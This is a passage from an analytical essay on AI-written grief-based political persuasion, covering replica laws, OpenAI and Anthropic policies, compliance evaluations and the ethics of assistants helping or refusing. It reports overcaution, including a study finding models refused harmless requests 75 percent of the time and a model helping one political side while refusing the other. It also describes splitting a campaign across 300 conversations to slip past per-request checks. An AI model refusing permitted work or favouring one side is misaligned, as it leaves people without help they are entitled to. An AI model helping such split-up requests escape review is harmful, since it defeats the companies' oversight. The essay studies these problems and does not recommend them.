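Laws on replicas of the dead mostly began as protection for celebrities' estates. New York's 2020 law covered digital replicas only of performers, such as actors and singers, and exempted replicas that carried a conspicuous disclaimer. Legislators there worried that audiences would think the estate had approved the performance, a belief that a disclaimer can correct. A disclaimer about AI does not resolve the Arizona judges' concern that a listener would mistake a sister's opinion for her brother's.

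California's law covers anyone whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died or gained it because of their death. That might include the victim of a notorious shooting. Since 2025 the law has also restricted unauthorised digital replicas in films and recordings, with damages of at least $10,000. Tennessee's ELVIS Act (2024) protects the voice and likeness of every individual, famous or not, and passes that protection to their heirs.

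All these laws let whoever inherits the rights authorise a replica, so a family that makes its own labelled replica faces little legal risk under them. Under California's law, if several people inherit the rights, those who hold more than half of the total interest decide. If a murdered girl leaves no husband or children and her parents inherit equally, neither parent can authorise a replica alone. This is close to the rule that either parent should be able to block a political replica, although legislators probably wrote California's law with film stars' estates in mind.

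However, the law may not apply to a political replica. California exempts political campaigns from its general rule on using a dead person's likeness, and its newer provisions on replicas have exceptions for public affairs and commentary. These exceptions protect journalists and satirists, but they might also protect an outsider who simulates a victim to support a law that the victim's family opposes. The EU's data protection rules wouldn't help the family either, because they cover only living people and let each member state set its own rules on dead people's data.

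An invented victim has no heirs, so nobody can sue on her behalf. If a group passes her off as real to collect donations, it may be committing fraud. If it only wants votes or a new law, American law may well protect the lie. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the federal law that made it a crime for Xavier Alvarez to claim falsely, at a public meeting, that he held the Medal of Honor. Four of the six justices in the majority wrote that the government could have exposed such lies with a public database of medal recipients. No such database exists for victims, and a politician who asked a weeping stranger to prove that her child had lived would risk looking cruel if the child had been real.

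## What do AI companies' rules allow, and do their models follow them?

Most socially unrebuttable messages are legal, so whether an AI assistant will help write one depends mainly on the company that runs the assistant. The company's usage policy sets out what customers may do with its AI, and the company enforces it by warning people or closing their accounts. The company's behaviour specification describes how the model should respond, and the company trains the model to follow it.

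OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid lying about who is speaking, and OpenAI also restricts bulk political messaging. Neither has a rule about how hard a message is to rebut.

### OpenAI's rules on campaigning

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid customers from manipulating or deceiving people or exploiting their vulnerabilities. The banned uses include impersonation, political campaigning and lobbying. Taken literally, the ban on campaigning would forbid someone from asking ChatGPT to tidy up their speech for a city council candidate.

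OpenAI's 2026 help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines the term much more narrowly, covering only scaled campaign messaging, which is content produced or distributed in bulk for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Customers may get help with slogans and with speeches, scripts and talking points that a person will deliver. They may not use OpenAI's services to create campaign emails, texts or robocalls, tailor messages to particular groups of voters, or run a campaign chatbot for the public. Tailored messages are forbidden even if a person checks each one before it goes out. The article also forbids fake testimonials and fake letters from voters. The limits apply to everyone, including volunteers with no official role.

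The October update to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), published two weeks before the midterm elections, repeated the ban and specified that it covers images and video. OpenAI also began answering requests for pictures of election interference with cartoons, so that people are less likely to mistake an imagined scene for evidence. A cartoon of a dead child would also be hard to mistake for a recording, but disagreeing with its message in front of the child's parents would be no easier for a lawmaker.

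### Is a plea for a gun law campaigning?

The Shotline's calls probably didn't count as campaigning under OpenAI's definition, even though there were more than 100,000 of them, because they concerned a bill in Congress rather than a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. But some states let voters decide on gun laws directly, as Oregon did in 2022. A group that produced the same messages in bulk for a ballot measure would break the rule.

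Joaquin Oliver's message also ends with a warning to lawmakers that "we'll find somebody who will". OpenAI counts implied advocacy as campaigning, so a strict reviewer could treat this line as opposing the re-election of whoever receives the call. Uzi Garcia's gentler message would be less likely to break this rule, though it may be harder to rebut.

The ban on lobbying is less clear, because the help article mentions lobbying without defining it. In everyday speech, anyone who asks a lawmaker to pass a bill is lobbying. If OpenAI means that, a father could get help with a speech for a candidate but not with his testimony for a bill named after his son. OpenAI probably means professional or large-scale lobbying, as it does with campaigning, but a parent who read the rules carefully could not be sure.

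OpenAI's rule on likenesses probably allows a replica of a dead child if it is clearly labelled. The rule forbids using someone's likeness or voice without their consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". Few dead children can have agreed to a replica, but a clear label should prevent the confusion. The rule does not mention relatives, so a stranger could make a labelled replica of a murdered girl under the same conditions as her mother.

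### The rule on targeted manipulation

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) tells the model not to provide content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". No user or developer can override this rule. OpenAI has since revised the document, but the summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions in its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to this rule.

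In the rule's examples, the model should write a persuasive speech for a candidate if it is for a general audience. It should refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, and offer a letter that isn't aimed at him personally.

The rule on targeted manipulation probably doesn't cover the engineered campaign. The messages could address voters in general, and the consultant wants to keep opponents quiet, which doesn't require changing their views. The rule would apply if the consultant asked for a message that exploited one senator's grief for her own son.

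The rule may also block requests it shouldn't. One of its forbidden examples is a letter to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. That example includes no mention of fear, guilt or a trick, so choosing the audience seems to be enough to break the rule. By the same reasoning, the model might refuse to help a mother write a letter appealing to her own senator's record and faith, as constituents have always done. Her letter may be allowed because the rule uses the word "manipulate", but the abortion example makes that uncertain.

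Another passage of the Model Spec comes closer to addressing the harm that socially unrebuttable messages do. In it, OpenAI commits to not letting its models be used for "eroding participation in civic processes". A campaign that frightens people out of speaking at public hearings arguably does that. But this is a broad commitment by the company, and none of the examples under the political rule applies it to silencing opponents.

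### What the model cannot see

A group that plans to pass off an invented victim as real can ask for a first-person story about a girl who died in a school shooting without mentioning that plan. Its request then looks the same as one from a group that will label the story as fiction. Under the Model Spec's rule on illicit behaviour, the model should assume good intentions when a user's intent is unclear, and should never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. That is sensible in most cases, since a liar would give a reassuring answer and honest users would resent the question, but it means the model will often write the story.

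A consultant can hide scale in the same way by asking for one speech in each of 300 conversations, so that each request looks like the parent's. OpenAI acknowledges that the model can do little about violations that depend on how people later use the text, and that it mainly handles these by other means. Staff who monitor accounts could notice the 300 conversations, though probably not what the group did with its one story.

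### Anthropic's rules

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms. It focuses on deception and has no general ban on campaigning or lobbying. Customers may not impersonate real people or create fake personas to mislead an audience about where content comes from. They may not hide who is paying for a message meant to influence the public or officials. They also may not make bulk automated calls to voters or officials if the calls conceal that they are artificial.

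The Shotline would satisfy the rule on automated calls because its messages disclosed the AI voices. A consultant who wanted hundreds of true stories for a ballot measure could probably use Claude too, as long as the messages named their sponsor. An earlier version of the policy also banned campaign targeting based on personal profiles, but the current election rules do not.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's rules allow labelled replicas. They forbid impersonation that would "falsely attribute content", but exempt "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". A replica of a dead boy asking for a gun law isn't parody or satire, and his parents probably wouldn't call it fiction. If the label discloses only that the voice is AI-generated, the opinion is still attributed to the boy, as in the Pelkey video. A label reading "written by his parents" would fit the rule better.

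Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude applies its honesty rules to what Claude sincerely asserts. Claude therefore isn't lying when it writes a persuasive speech at a user's request, even if the speech argues for something Claude would not assert itself. Whether Claude should write it depends on the potential harm, including harm to people outside the conversation.

The constitution sets a stricter standard for Claude's own attempts to influence people. Claude may appeal to someone's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, which is close to the test of whether a feeling bears on the claim. Under that standard, Claude should not tell a user that doubting a gun bill dishonours murdered children. It could still help a father write a speech making that argument to a committee, unless it judged that the harm outweighed the benefit.

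### Other companies

Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI forbids undisclosed impersonation of a person, living or dead, that is meant to deceive. It is unusual in mentioning the dead, and it does not rule out a labelled replica. Meta's terms for its Llama models forbid impersonating people without consent or a legal right. The 2025 policy of xAI, which makes Grok, was looser and mostly required users to obey the law and not harm people.

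ElevenLabs, whose service made the Shotline's voices, has customers confirm that they have the rights or consent to clone a voice. The victims' parents could presumably do that. Midjourney, which makes images, has a much broader political rule. According to ConductAtlas, users may not make pictures for a political campaign or to sway an election. That would rule out even a gentle portrait of a dead child for a ballot measure, and perhaps for a campaign about a bill.

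### The five requests under the rules

The table applies OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules to the five test requests, assuming that the company knows what the user plans to do.

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent's speech | Allowed, unless "lobbying" includes one parent's plea | Allowed | A real person delivers it |
| The labelled replica | Probably allowed, with the same doubt about lobbying | Probably allowed if the label says who wrote the words | Disclosure |
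| The labelled invention | Allowed, but not in bulk for an election | Allowed as disclosed fiction | Disclosure |
| The passed-off victim | Forbidden | Forbidden | Deception |
| The engineered campaign | Forbidden | Probably allowed if the stories are true and the sponsor is named | Scale and subject |

The companies disagree only about the engineered campaign. OpenAI forbids it because it involves hundreds of messages about a ballot measure. If the consultant wanted the same messages for a bill in the state legislature, the effect on opponents would be the same, but OpenAI's definition of campaigning would no longer apply. Whether OpenAI allowed the messages would then depend on what it means by lobbying.

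None of these decisions depends on how socially difficult the message makes it to disagree. Suppose a mother asks for a speech that explains a gun-storage bill and ends with an offer to take questions. Another mother asks for the same speech, but wants it to end with "If you vote no, come and explain it to my son." Lawmakers would find the second speech far harder to oppose, but the rules treat the requests alike. OpenAI's rule does prohibit a student from generating 200 dull emails about how a ballot measure would affect sales tax, although anyone could answer the emails without embarrassment.

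A few general clauses come close to forbidding such persuasion. Anthropic forbids using Claude to shame or intimidate individuals, and telling a lawmaker "you don't care. You never did" is an attempt to shame her. But the clause is in a list of cruel and abusive conduct that includes bullying. If Anthropic applied it to criticism of politicians' records, Claude could hardly help anyone attack a politician.

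Anthropic also forbids discouraging legitimate political participation "through deception or intimidation". A message that makes people afraid to speak at a hearing discourages participation, but the policy gives no example that would settle whether fear of looking cruel counts as intimidation. OpenAI's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities has the same problem as Rudinow's definition of manipulation, because reluctance to hurt a bereaved family is hardly a weakness.

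One likely reason for the omission is that a company has no way to measure how socially risky it will be to disagree, because that depends on who is listening. By contrast, it can count messages and can sometimes check whether a speaker exists.

### Do the models follow the rules?

OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Training may lag behind revisions or accidentally teach behaviour that the rules forbid.

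*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six companies against the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write prompts to test each rule and kept 20 per rule, or 2,360 in total. AI models then judged whether each response complied. The main measure was how often a company's models followed its own rules, as judged by its own model. Anthropic's models did so 82 percent of the time, OpenAI's 76 percent and Google's 64 percent.

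GPT-4.1 scored 79 percent on OpenAI's rules overall, but lower on some important ones, including the rule against political manipulation. Twenty prompts are too few to show precisely how much lower. A model that follows a rule on 14 of 20 prompts scores 70 percent, but its true rate on similar prompts could plausibly be between about 48 and 85 percent.

A model can also score low because the judge reads a rule too literally. When the researchers tested OpenAI's rule about preventing imminent harm, the judges failed models for explaining how to perform CPR, because the rule requires a disclaimer and generic advice. A judge that applied the political rule just as literally might fail a model for helping a mother write to her senator. The results are also old, since OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026 and the Anthropic rules in the study date from 2023.

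OpenAI has since published its own test, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which used 596 prompts to cover 225 parts of the Model Spec and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the answers. Compliance rose from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87 percent. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously.

Guo and Wolfe give no separate result for the political rule, and with fewer than three prompts for each part of the document, such a result would mean little. They also used simple, everyday requests and left out attempts to trick the model. The test did not cover a consultant who splits a campaign across hundreds of conversations.

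### Unequal help for opposing sides

A model could follow every rule and still bias a debate by helping one side more than the other. Andrew Pollack and Manuel Oliver each lost a child in the Parkland school shooting and drew opposite conclusions about gun laws. If an assistant wrote Oliver a moving speech and Pollack one full of caveats, it would make Oliver's case harder to answer than Pollack's.

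Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of imbalance in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They gave models matching requests to praise and to criticize subjects on opposite sides of American politics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long, harsh critique of Christianity, but refused to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a more qualified criticism instead.

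The researchers used an AI judge to produce two scores. For "sentiment consistency", the judge compared the two answers in a pair for differences in framing, such as caveats that appeared in only one. For "helpfulness consistency", it rated each answer separately as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. Higher percentages are better on both.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
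|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2 | 78.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1 | 82.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5 | 95.1 |

The low sentiment scores suggest that all the leading models in the table framed opposing subjects differently fairly often. The helpfulness score is an average, so it can fail to show unequal help. If the three ratings count as 0, 50 and 100, a model that helps one side fully and refuses the other averages 50, the same as a model that treats both sides equally by giving each partial help.

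The last two rows show what happened when the researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to be more consistent. They used about 500 prompts for each quality. On the prompts that trained balance, the reward was

reward = balance × helpfulness

so a perfectly balanced answer that helped nobody earned nothing. A model trained for balance alone could have learned to hedge on every subject, while one trained only for helpfulness could have learned to argue uncritically for whatever the user wanted.

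After training, the small model scored higher on both measures than every leading model in the study. A large gain was likely, since the training rewarded much the same qualities that the test measured. But the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge in training and GPT-5.5 in the test, so the model had not simply learned to score well with one judge. The result suggests that companies could reduce this bias fairly cheaply.

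Consistency would not necessarily make messages easier to answer. An assistant could write Oliver and Pollack equally accusing speeches, so that nobody could decently contradict either father. Phan and colleagues expect poor sentiment scores from a model that uncritically takes whatever side the user wants. But their judge measures how far the two answers differ, so two equally accusing speeches might score well.

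### The companies' own political tests

Anthropic tests whether Claude engages equally well with prompts from across the political spectrum. A model would do badly if it wrote a long defence of one position and a single sentence for the opposing one. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports scores of 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures aren't comparable with those of Phan and colleagues, who used different prompts and scoring. A model could also give both sides equally long and thorough answers but add caveats to only one.

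In autumn 2025, OpenAI also announced a political bias test, which it says examines whether ChatGPT stays objective when people ask about politics. Objectivity matters to someone deciding how to vote, but it isn't what a bereaved parent is looking for when asking for a speech.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude follows its election rules, using 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 percent of the time. In longer simulated conversations, where someone tried step by step to run a covert influence operation with fake personas or invented content, Opus responded appropriately 94 percent of the time and Sonnet 90 percent. Deception therefore seems harder for the models to detect when it unfolds over several messages, as a request to pass someone off as a victim might.

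None of these tests reports results for requests that aim to make disagreement look cruel. Anthropic gives election misinformation as an example of a harmful request and campaign content as an example of a legitimate one. A consultant who asks for true stories that leave opponents unable to answer is asking for campaign content that contains no lies. Under the current rules, Anthropic's testers would probably classify that request as legitimate, and Claude would lose marks for refusing it.

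## Should an assistant write such a message when asked?

The big AI companies' rules let an assistant write most socially unrebuttable messages, but writing an allowed message can still be wrong. The argument for refusing has four premises.

1. The message works by making disagreement costly.
2. Making disagreement costly in this way wrongs listeners or opponents, even when the cause is just.
3. Anyone who knowingly helps with a wrong shares the blame for it.
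4. Refusing costs less than helping.

### Does the message work by making disagreement costly?

A parent's speech usually informs listeners, moves them and makes them reluctant to contradict the parent. When a mother describes finding her son, nobody can tell which of these effects changed a vote. Lines that accuse the listeners may not work, since the harshest guilt appeals tend to persuade poorly.

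Someone who favours refusing can reply by pointing to single lines. If a mother cuts "If you vote no, come and explain it to my son" from her speech, her listeners lose no fact about the death or the bill. The line only expresses her anger and makes it harder to vote no. So the first premise is true of some lines, and of a campaign whose consultant has said he wants opponents to look heartless, but not of most parents' speeches as a whole.

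### Is that a wrong, even in a good cause?

British broadcasters already work under a rule against this kind of pressure, so lawmakers may have grounds to object to it too, even though they chose a job in which people shout at them. The ASA, Britain's advertising regulator, enforces a code that forbids charity advertisements to imply that people who give nothing "lack proper feeling" or are neglecting a duty, however much good the charity does.

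Only half of that rule would suit politics, which this section of the code doesn't cover. Viewers have no duty to support a particular charity, but lawmakers do have responsibilities, and constituents must be free to say when lawmakers have failed in them. The half about lacking proper feeling fits politics better, because a lawmaker can oppose a gun bill and still care about dead children. A claim in a speech that she doesn't care is often false.

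### Does the helper share the blame?

An assistant never delivers the speech, so any blame it bears is for helping. Gardner (2007) argues in *Complicity and Causality* that accomplices change the world through what somebody else does. Someone who lends a burglar tools is an accomplice if the burglar uses them, even if the burglar could have got in without them.

*On Complicity and Compromise*, by the political theorists Lepora and Goodin (2013), offers a more detailed test, which is set out in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* (Katz, 2023). To be complicit, a helper must act voluntarily, contribute causally to the wrong, and know, or be in a position to know, that the other person is doing wrong and that the help will contribute. How wrong the help is depends on how bad the main wrong is, multiplied by how much the helper contributed. Suppose, in invented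 units, that one shaming line in a speech does 2 units of wrong and a campaign of 300 shaming messages does 100. An assistant that contributed half of each would be responsible for 1 unit in the first case and 50 in the second.

A contribution also counts for more when it comes late and nobody can undo it, according to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their book. An assistant's draft counts for less on this test, because it comes early and the user can change it until she speaks. The summary also distinguishes people who make a plan from people who go along with one. If a mother asks for something moving and the assistant suggests "You have his blood on your hands", the assistant has made the plan, whereas it does much less by correcting the spelling in a line she wrote.

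People can blame the company that runs an AI assistant, even if it makes no sense to blame the software. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), a philosophy article about harm from relationships with chatbots, argues that AI companies are morally responsible for such harm because they keep some control over their chatbots after release and can monitor how people use them. The same reasoning applies to a speech that an assistant writes.

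To convict someone of aiding and abetting, prosecutors typically have to prove that the person wanted the crime to succeed, not just that they knew about it, according to Just Security's guide to criminal liability for generative AI. Most messages that are socially impossible to rebut aren't crimes anyway, so the accusation against the company is moral.

A helper who shares some blame may still have been right to help. Katz imagines Carla, a mother on a low income who buys her daughter a dress for the first day of school from a huge retailer that uses slave-made goods. A fairly made dress would cost three times as much. Carla's purchase makes her complicit, but so slightly that the burden of the higher price on her family may outweigh it. Lepora and Goodin also accept that complicity can be the right choice if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. The third premise therefore shows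 that an assistant's maker has to justify the assistant's help, but not that the assistant must refuse.

### Is refusing cheap?

Refusing carries little risk for the company, which may face a scandal if its assistant writes something cruel but will rarely hear from a father who gave up on his speech. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested how readily models refuse by asking models from seven families for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models declined 75 percent of the time, even when the help could not have served a dangerous purpose and the model had discussed what was wrong with the rule. Writing a speech breaks no rule, so the figure doesn't predict how often models would turn away a bereaved parent. But it shows that models can identify a good reason to help and still refuse, leaving the user without help.

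A defender of refusal can reduce this drawback by having the assistant decline only the shaming lines and write the rest of the speech. That is a good reply, but the assistant would then be helping conditionally rather than refusing.

### Speechwriters, advertisers and lawyers

People have long written persuasion for hire, and they disagree about how much responsibility they bear for it. ProRhetoric's *Speechwriting, right or wrong* describes a speechwriter between jobs who would happily argue for or against a casino. ProRhetoric's *The Speechwriter's Code of Ethics* sets a stricter standard, under which speechwriters serve the listeners as well as the speaker and confront a client who wants to include deceptive, misleading or false material. But the code has no rule against a true story that shames people into silence, and a writer who has confronted the client may still write the speech.

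Critics also complain that speechwriting deceives audiences. Świątczak-Wasilewska's *The ethics of speechwriting* cites Knapp and Hulbert's charge that it can give a false impression of the speaker's knowledge or competence. This matters when a speech makes a minister seem to understand a budget she has never read. It matters much less for a bereaved father, because listeners trust that he lived through the loss, not that he chose every word. They would have reason to complain if the assistant had made up one of his memories.

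Advertising agencies work for causes too, as MullenLowe did for the Shotline. In charity advertisements, the British code also protects the dignity of the people the charity is appealing for. An agency following that standard would have to ask whether a replica of a dead child respects the child, as well as whether it raises money.

Lawyers represent clients they dislike, but courts limit the arguments they may use. American judges forbid the "Golden Rule" argument, in which a lawyer asks jurors to put themselves in the victim's place. In *People v. Vance* (2010), a California appeals court called the tactic "universally condemned across the nation" and reversed a murder conviction because the prosecutor had used it so blatantly. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces also bars asking court-martial members to imagine being a victim's close relative. The ban also covers civil cases.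 Delaware Courts' *Bifferato Forum on Ethical Issues* describes a 1976 case in which the state's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because a lawyer had asked jurors to imagine being his client, who had lost the sight of one eye.

The courts' ban on asking jurors to imagine themselves in a victim's place shouldn't extend to politics. Jurors have to judge one person's case impartially, whereas a lawmaker should imagine what it is like to lose a child before she decides how much a gun law matters. An assistant can therefore write "Imagine that this was your kitchen." But the courts punished a tactic without telling lawyers to abandon their clients, and an assistant can likewise refuse a tactic and still help the user make their case. It has some reason to be stricter than a lawyer, because a lawyer faces another lawyer and a judge who can interrupt, while nobody will interrupt a mother at a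 hearing.

### The argument for helping

People who want the assistant to write whatever the parent asks for start from free expression. OpenAI says that training its models to follow only the instructions it thought good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the business ethically. If the model should help that user without a lecture, it would be strange for it not to do the same for a grieving mother.

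The parent also has a claim to be heard. A trade association that opposes a gun bill has lawyers and speechwriters, while a father who drives a bus has one evening to prepare for the hearing, with whatever help he can find. If the assistant refuses to help him, the association will still have its professional help.

A company that refuses must also decide whose grief people may use. In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) argues that refusal is an exercise of power, shaped by how institutions manage their own risks, rather than a neutral safeguard. The paper supports this with argument rather than measurement, but the worry is reasonable. A company anxious about its reputation might help with messages about griefs that its staff and critics find sympathetic and refuse the rest.

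Finally, some users can go elsewhere. Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, reports the Wesleyan Media Project's count of 220 AI-generated political advertisements before the 2026 midterm elections, with $137 million spent on them by 11 October. Some invented whole scenes, and some carried no label. The spending averages more than $600,000 per advertisement, and a campaign with that budget can hire a writer if an assistant refuses, which the bus driver can't do.

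The free-speech part of this case is weaker than it looks. The right to speak doesn't entitle anyone to a ghostwriter, so a company that declines to write a line has not censored anybody. But a company that offers to write for everyone needs a reason to turn a particular group away.

The argument that another tool would write the message anyway is even weaker. Gardner discusses an arms dealer who says that if he didn't sell the weapons, somebody else would. That would justify his sales only if he made them to prevent other dealers' sales, which he didn't. Likewise, an assistant's maker can't excuse a cruel speech by pointing to its competitors if the aim was to keep a customer. It would have a better excuse if its assistant wrote a fairer speech to keep the parent from getting a crueller one elsewhere.

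### Help on conditions

Under conditional help, the assistant writes the testimony and makes it as moving as the facts allow. It keeps the speaker's experience separate from the policy claim, so that a listener can question the bill without questioning the speaker's account of the death. It also makes clear whose words they are and leaves out lines that portray anyone who disagrees as cruel.

As an example, suppose that Ruth Keller, an invented mother, asks for a script for a replica of her son Danny. She will play it to a committee that is about to vote on a gun-storage bill. An assistant that simply tried to make the script powerful might write this:

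> I'm Danny. I was nine. I found a gun in my friend's kitchen, and now I'll never be ten. You could have saved me. If you vote no tomorrow, you're telling my mom I didn't matter, and nobody with a heart could do that.

An assistant that helps on conditions could offer this instead:

> I'm Ruth Keller, and Danny was my son. He was nine. He found a loaded gun in his friend's kitchen, in a drawer under the takeout menus, and it went off in his hand. I'm asking you to vote for the storage bill, which would make owners lock up their guns in homes with children. If it had been law, I think the owner would have locked that drawer, and Danny would be ten now. I can't prove it. This bill has sat in committee for two years, and I am angry about that. Some of you think it won't work. I want to hear why, here or in private.

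| Original | Revision | Reason for the change | What the speech loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm Danny." | "I'm Ruth Keller, and Danny was my son." | Listeners know whose opinion they are hearing | The shock of hearing the child |
| "I found a gun in my friend's kitchen" | The loaded gun, the drawer and the menus | The details show what a lock would have had to prevent | Probably nothing |
| "You could have saved me." | What the bill requires, followed by "I think" and "I can't prove it" | There is now a claim about a law, which people can question | Certainty, and an opponent can quote the admission |
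| "you're telling my mom I didn't matter" | "This bill has sat in committee for two years, and I am angry about that." | Ruth blames lawmakers for what they did, not for a message they never sent | Some of the guilt |
| "nobody with a heart could do that" | "Some of you think it won't work. I want to hear why" | Opponents can answer without first proving that they have a heart | The fear that might have kept them quiet |

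A detail like the takeout menus has to come from Ruth. If the assistant made one up, she would be giving false testimony about her son's death, perhaps without noticing. It should ask her what she remembers, or leave a gap for her to fill.

If Ruth still wants the replica, she could first tell the committee, "I wrote these words, and AI made the voice." Danny's voice could then describe what happened in the kitchen, and Ruth would ask the committee to pass the bill herself. The Arizona judges in the Pelkey case held that no disclaimer could fix a video in which a dead man spoke words his sister had written. Their objection would still apply to Danny's account, but at least the replica would not express a view on the bill.

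If the bereaved mother wants the line about having a heart, the assistant can explain in a sentence why it left the line out and keep working on the rest, and she can add the line herself. Correcting the commas in a speech that contains her own harsh line would make the assistant only very slightly complicit, and abandoning her the night before a hearing would be worse.

Ruth might lose the vote because of the revision. Her blunter lines would probably have persuaded few people privately, but a lawmaker who would have voted yes out of fear may now vote no. If the bill fails by one vote and would have saved four children a year, the assistant's revision helped cause those deaths. Defenders of conditional help can't dismiss this. Their best reply is that the assistant would make the same changes for parents who support useless or harmful bills, and that it usually can't tell which bills those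 are.

Someone who favours refusing could object that the revised speech is more dangerous, because Ruth now sounds fair as well as bereaved, and Uzi Garcia's gentle message was harder to answer than Joaquin Oliver's angry one. This is partly right, because no edit can or should remove the standing her loss gives her. But an opponent who says that the bill has no means of enforcement is now doing what Ruth asked.

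People may also suspect the assistant of policing a mother's tone, and demands for calm speech have often shut out people with less power. But the revision keeps her anger and directs it at a two-year delay. If the assistant had removed "I am angry about that," it would have gone too far.

### One policy for everyone

A speechwriter can meet the one client she is deciding whether to help, but an assistant's maker chooses a policy for millions of requests and knows little about most of them.

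Suppose 1,000 people ask for a monologue by a dead child, and 20 of them plan to pass it off as a real recording. If the assistant refuses everyone and half of the 20 find another tool, it has stopped ten deceptions and turned away 980 honest people, or 98 for each deception stopped. If 400 were planning to deceive, the same policy would stop 200 deceptions and turn away 600 honest people, or three for each. Refusing everyone looks foolish in the first case and arguable in the second. The real proportion therefore matters, and only the companies are in a position to estimate it.

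Helping only on certain conditions, such as a label, does little to stop a determined liar, who can delete the label in seconds. It mainly helps honest people who would otherwise mislead their listeners by accident, for instance by letting a replica give opinions that the child never held.

An assistant should respond to the purposes a user states and not guess at hidden ones. Katz describes a man who works at the only knife shop in town and sells a knife to a customer whose words and behaviour suggest that he is about to go on a stabbing spree. The seller is to blame because he had good reason to know what the customer intended, and he is strongly complicit because the customer would have struggled to get a knife anywhere else. He would not be to blame if the customer had seemed ordinary. Similarly, a consultant who asks for messages that make opponents look heartless has told the assistant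 what the messages are for, while a mother who asks for a sad speech has given no such warning.

The number of messages also matters. A human writer would need weeks to invent 300 dead children for one client, and would notice what she was doing. An assistant can do it in an afternoon without seeing the total if the client splits the work across conversations. Lepora and Goodin list frequency among the factors that make a helper more complicit, so the company that runs the assistant has a duty to look for such patterns across accounts.

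### Testing the policy on mirror pairs

Whatever policy a company chooses, its assistant should give the same help to people on opposite sides. One way to check is to give the assistant a mirror pair, two requests that differ only in their politics.

In the first pair, one family lost a daughter to a man with a rifle and wants stricter gun laws. The other lost a daughter who was waiting for a pistol permit when her former partner killed her, and it wants looser ones. The first speech depends on the claim that stricter laws would have kept the rifle from the killer, and the second on the claim that looser laws would have let the daughter get her pistol in time. Neither family can prove its claim. If the assistant adds "I can't prove it" to one speech, it should add it to the other. The assistant takes a side if it slips research on the dangers of keeping a gun at home into the second speech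 but puts nothing comparable into the first, or if it cuts "You chose the gun lobby over my daughter" from the first but keeps "You left my daughter defenceless because you hate guns" in the second.

The second pair is harder. An opponent of abortion wants a monologue by a foetus, and a supporter of abortion rights wants one by a woman who died after doctors refused her an abortion. The woman's family can say what her opinions were, but a foetus has none to report, and the two sides disagree about whether it is a victim at all. The woman's script may also contain a disputed claim, if it has her blame the law for her death and the law's defenders say her doctors misread it.

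An assistant could write the woman's monologue but refuse the foetus's because nobody can know what a foetus would say. That would be fair only if it applied the same reason everywhere. A tester could check this by asking for a monologue in which a child who will be born in 2090 calls for action on climate change, since nobody can know what she would say either. If the assistant writes hers but not the foetus's, its stated reason wasn't the real one. The better policy is to write both the woman's and the foetus's monologues as labelled fiction and have each campaigner make the disputed claim in their own name: "I believe that this was a child", or "I believe that this law killed my sister."

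The assistant should also cut the same kinds of lines from both scripts. "If you defend abortion, you wanted me dead" and "If you defend this law, you wanted me dead" both accuse opponents of wanting the speaker dead. The script in the foetus's voice may also accuse its mother, which would hurt women in the audience who have had abortions and hold no public office. A consistent assistant would be just as careful with a script in which a dead boy accuses the neighbour who left a gun in a drawer.

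The victim's race may skew the help, as well as the politics of the request. When Phan and colleagues made the small model Qwen3-14B choose between outcomes that affected different groups, its choices put a substantially lower value on the lives of every non-white group than on white lives. Their consistency training narrowed these gaps. A tester should therefore also change only the victim's race and check whether the assistant writes an equally moving speech.

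Failing these tests would undermine any of the three positions, because a company that refuses requests from victims on only one side is helping the other side win.

### Verdicts on the five requests

| Request | Refuse | Help | Help on conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent's speech | Write it, unless the parent wants to shame opponents | Write it as asked | Write it without lines that call opponents heartless |
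| The labelled replica | Refuse | Write it as asked | Let the replica tell what happened, name the family as the author, and have the parent ask for the law |
| The labelled invention | Refuse if the group wants the story to win support for a law | Write it as asked | Write it with the label in the text, and ask for the real cases behind it |
| The passed-off victim | Refuse | Refuse if the user reveals the plan | Refuse, and offer a labelled version |
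| The engineered campaign | Refuse | Write it if every story is true | Refuse the plan, but help any of the speakers with their own speech |

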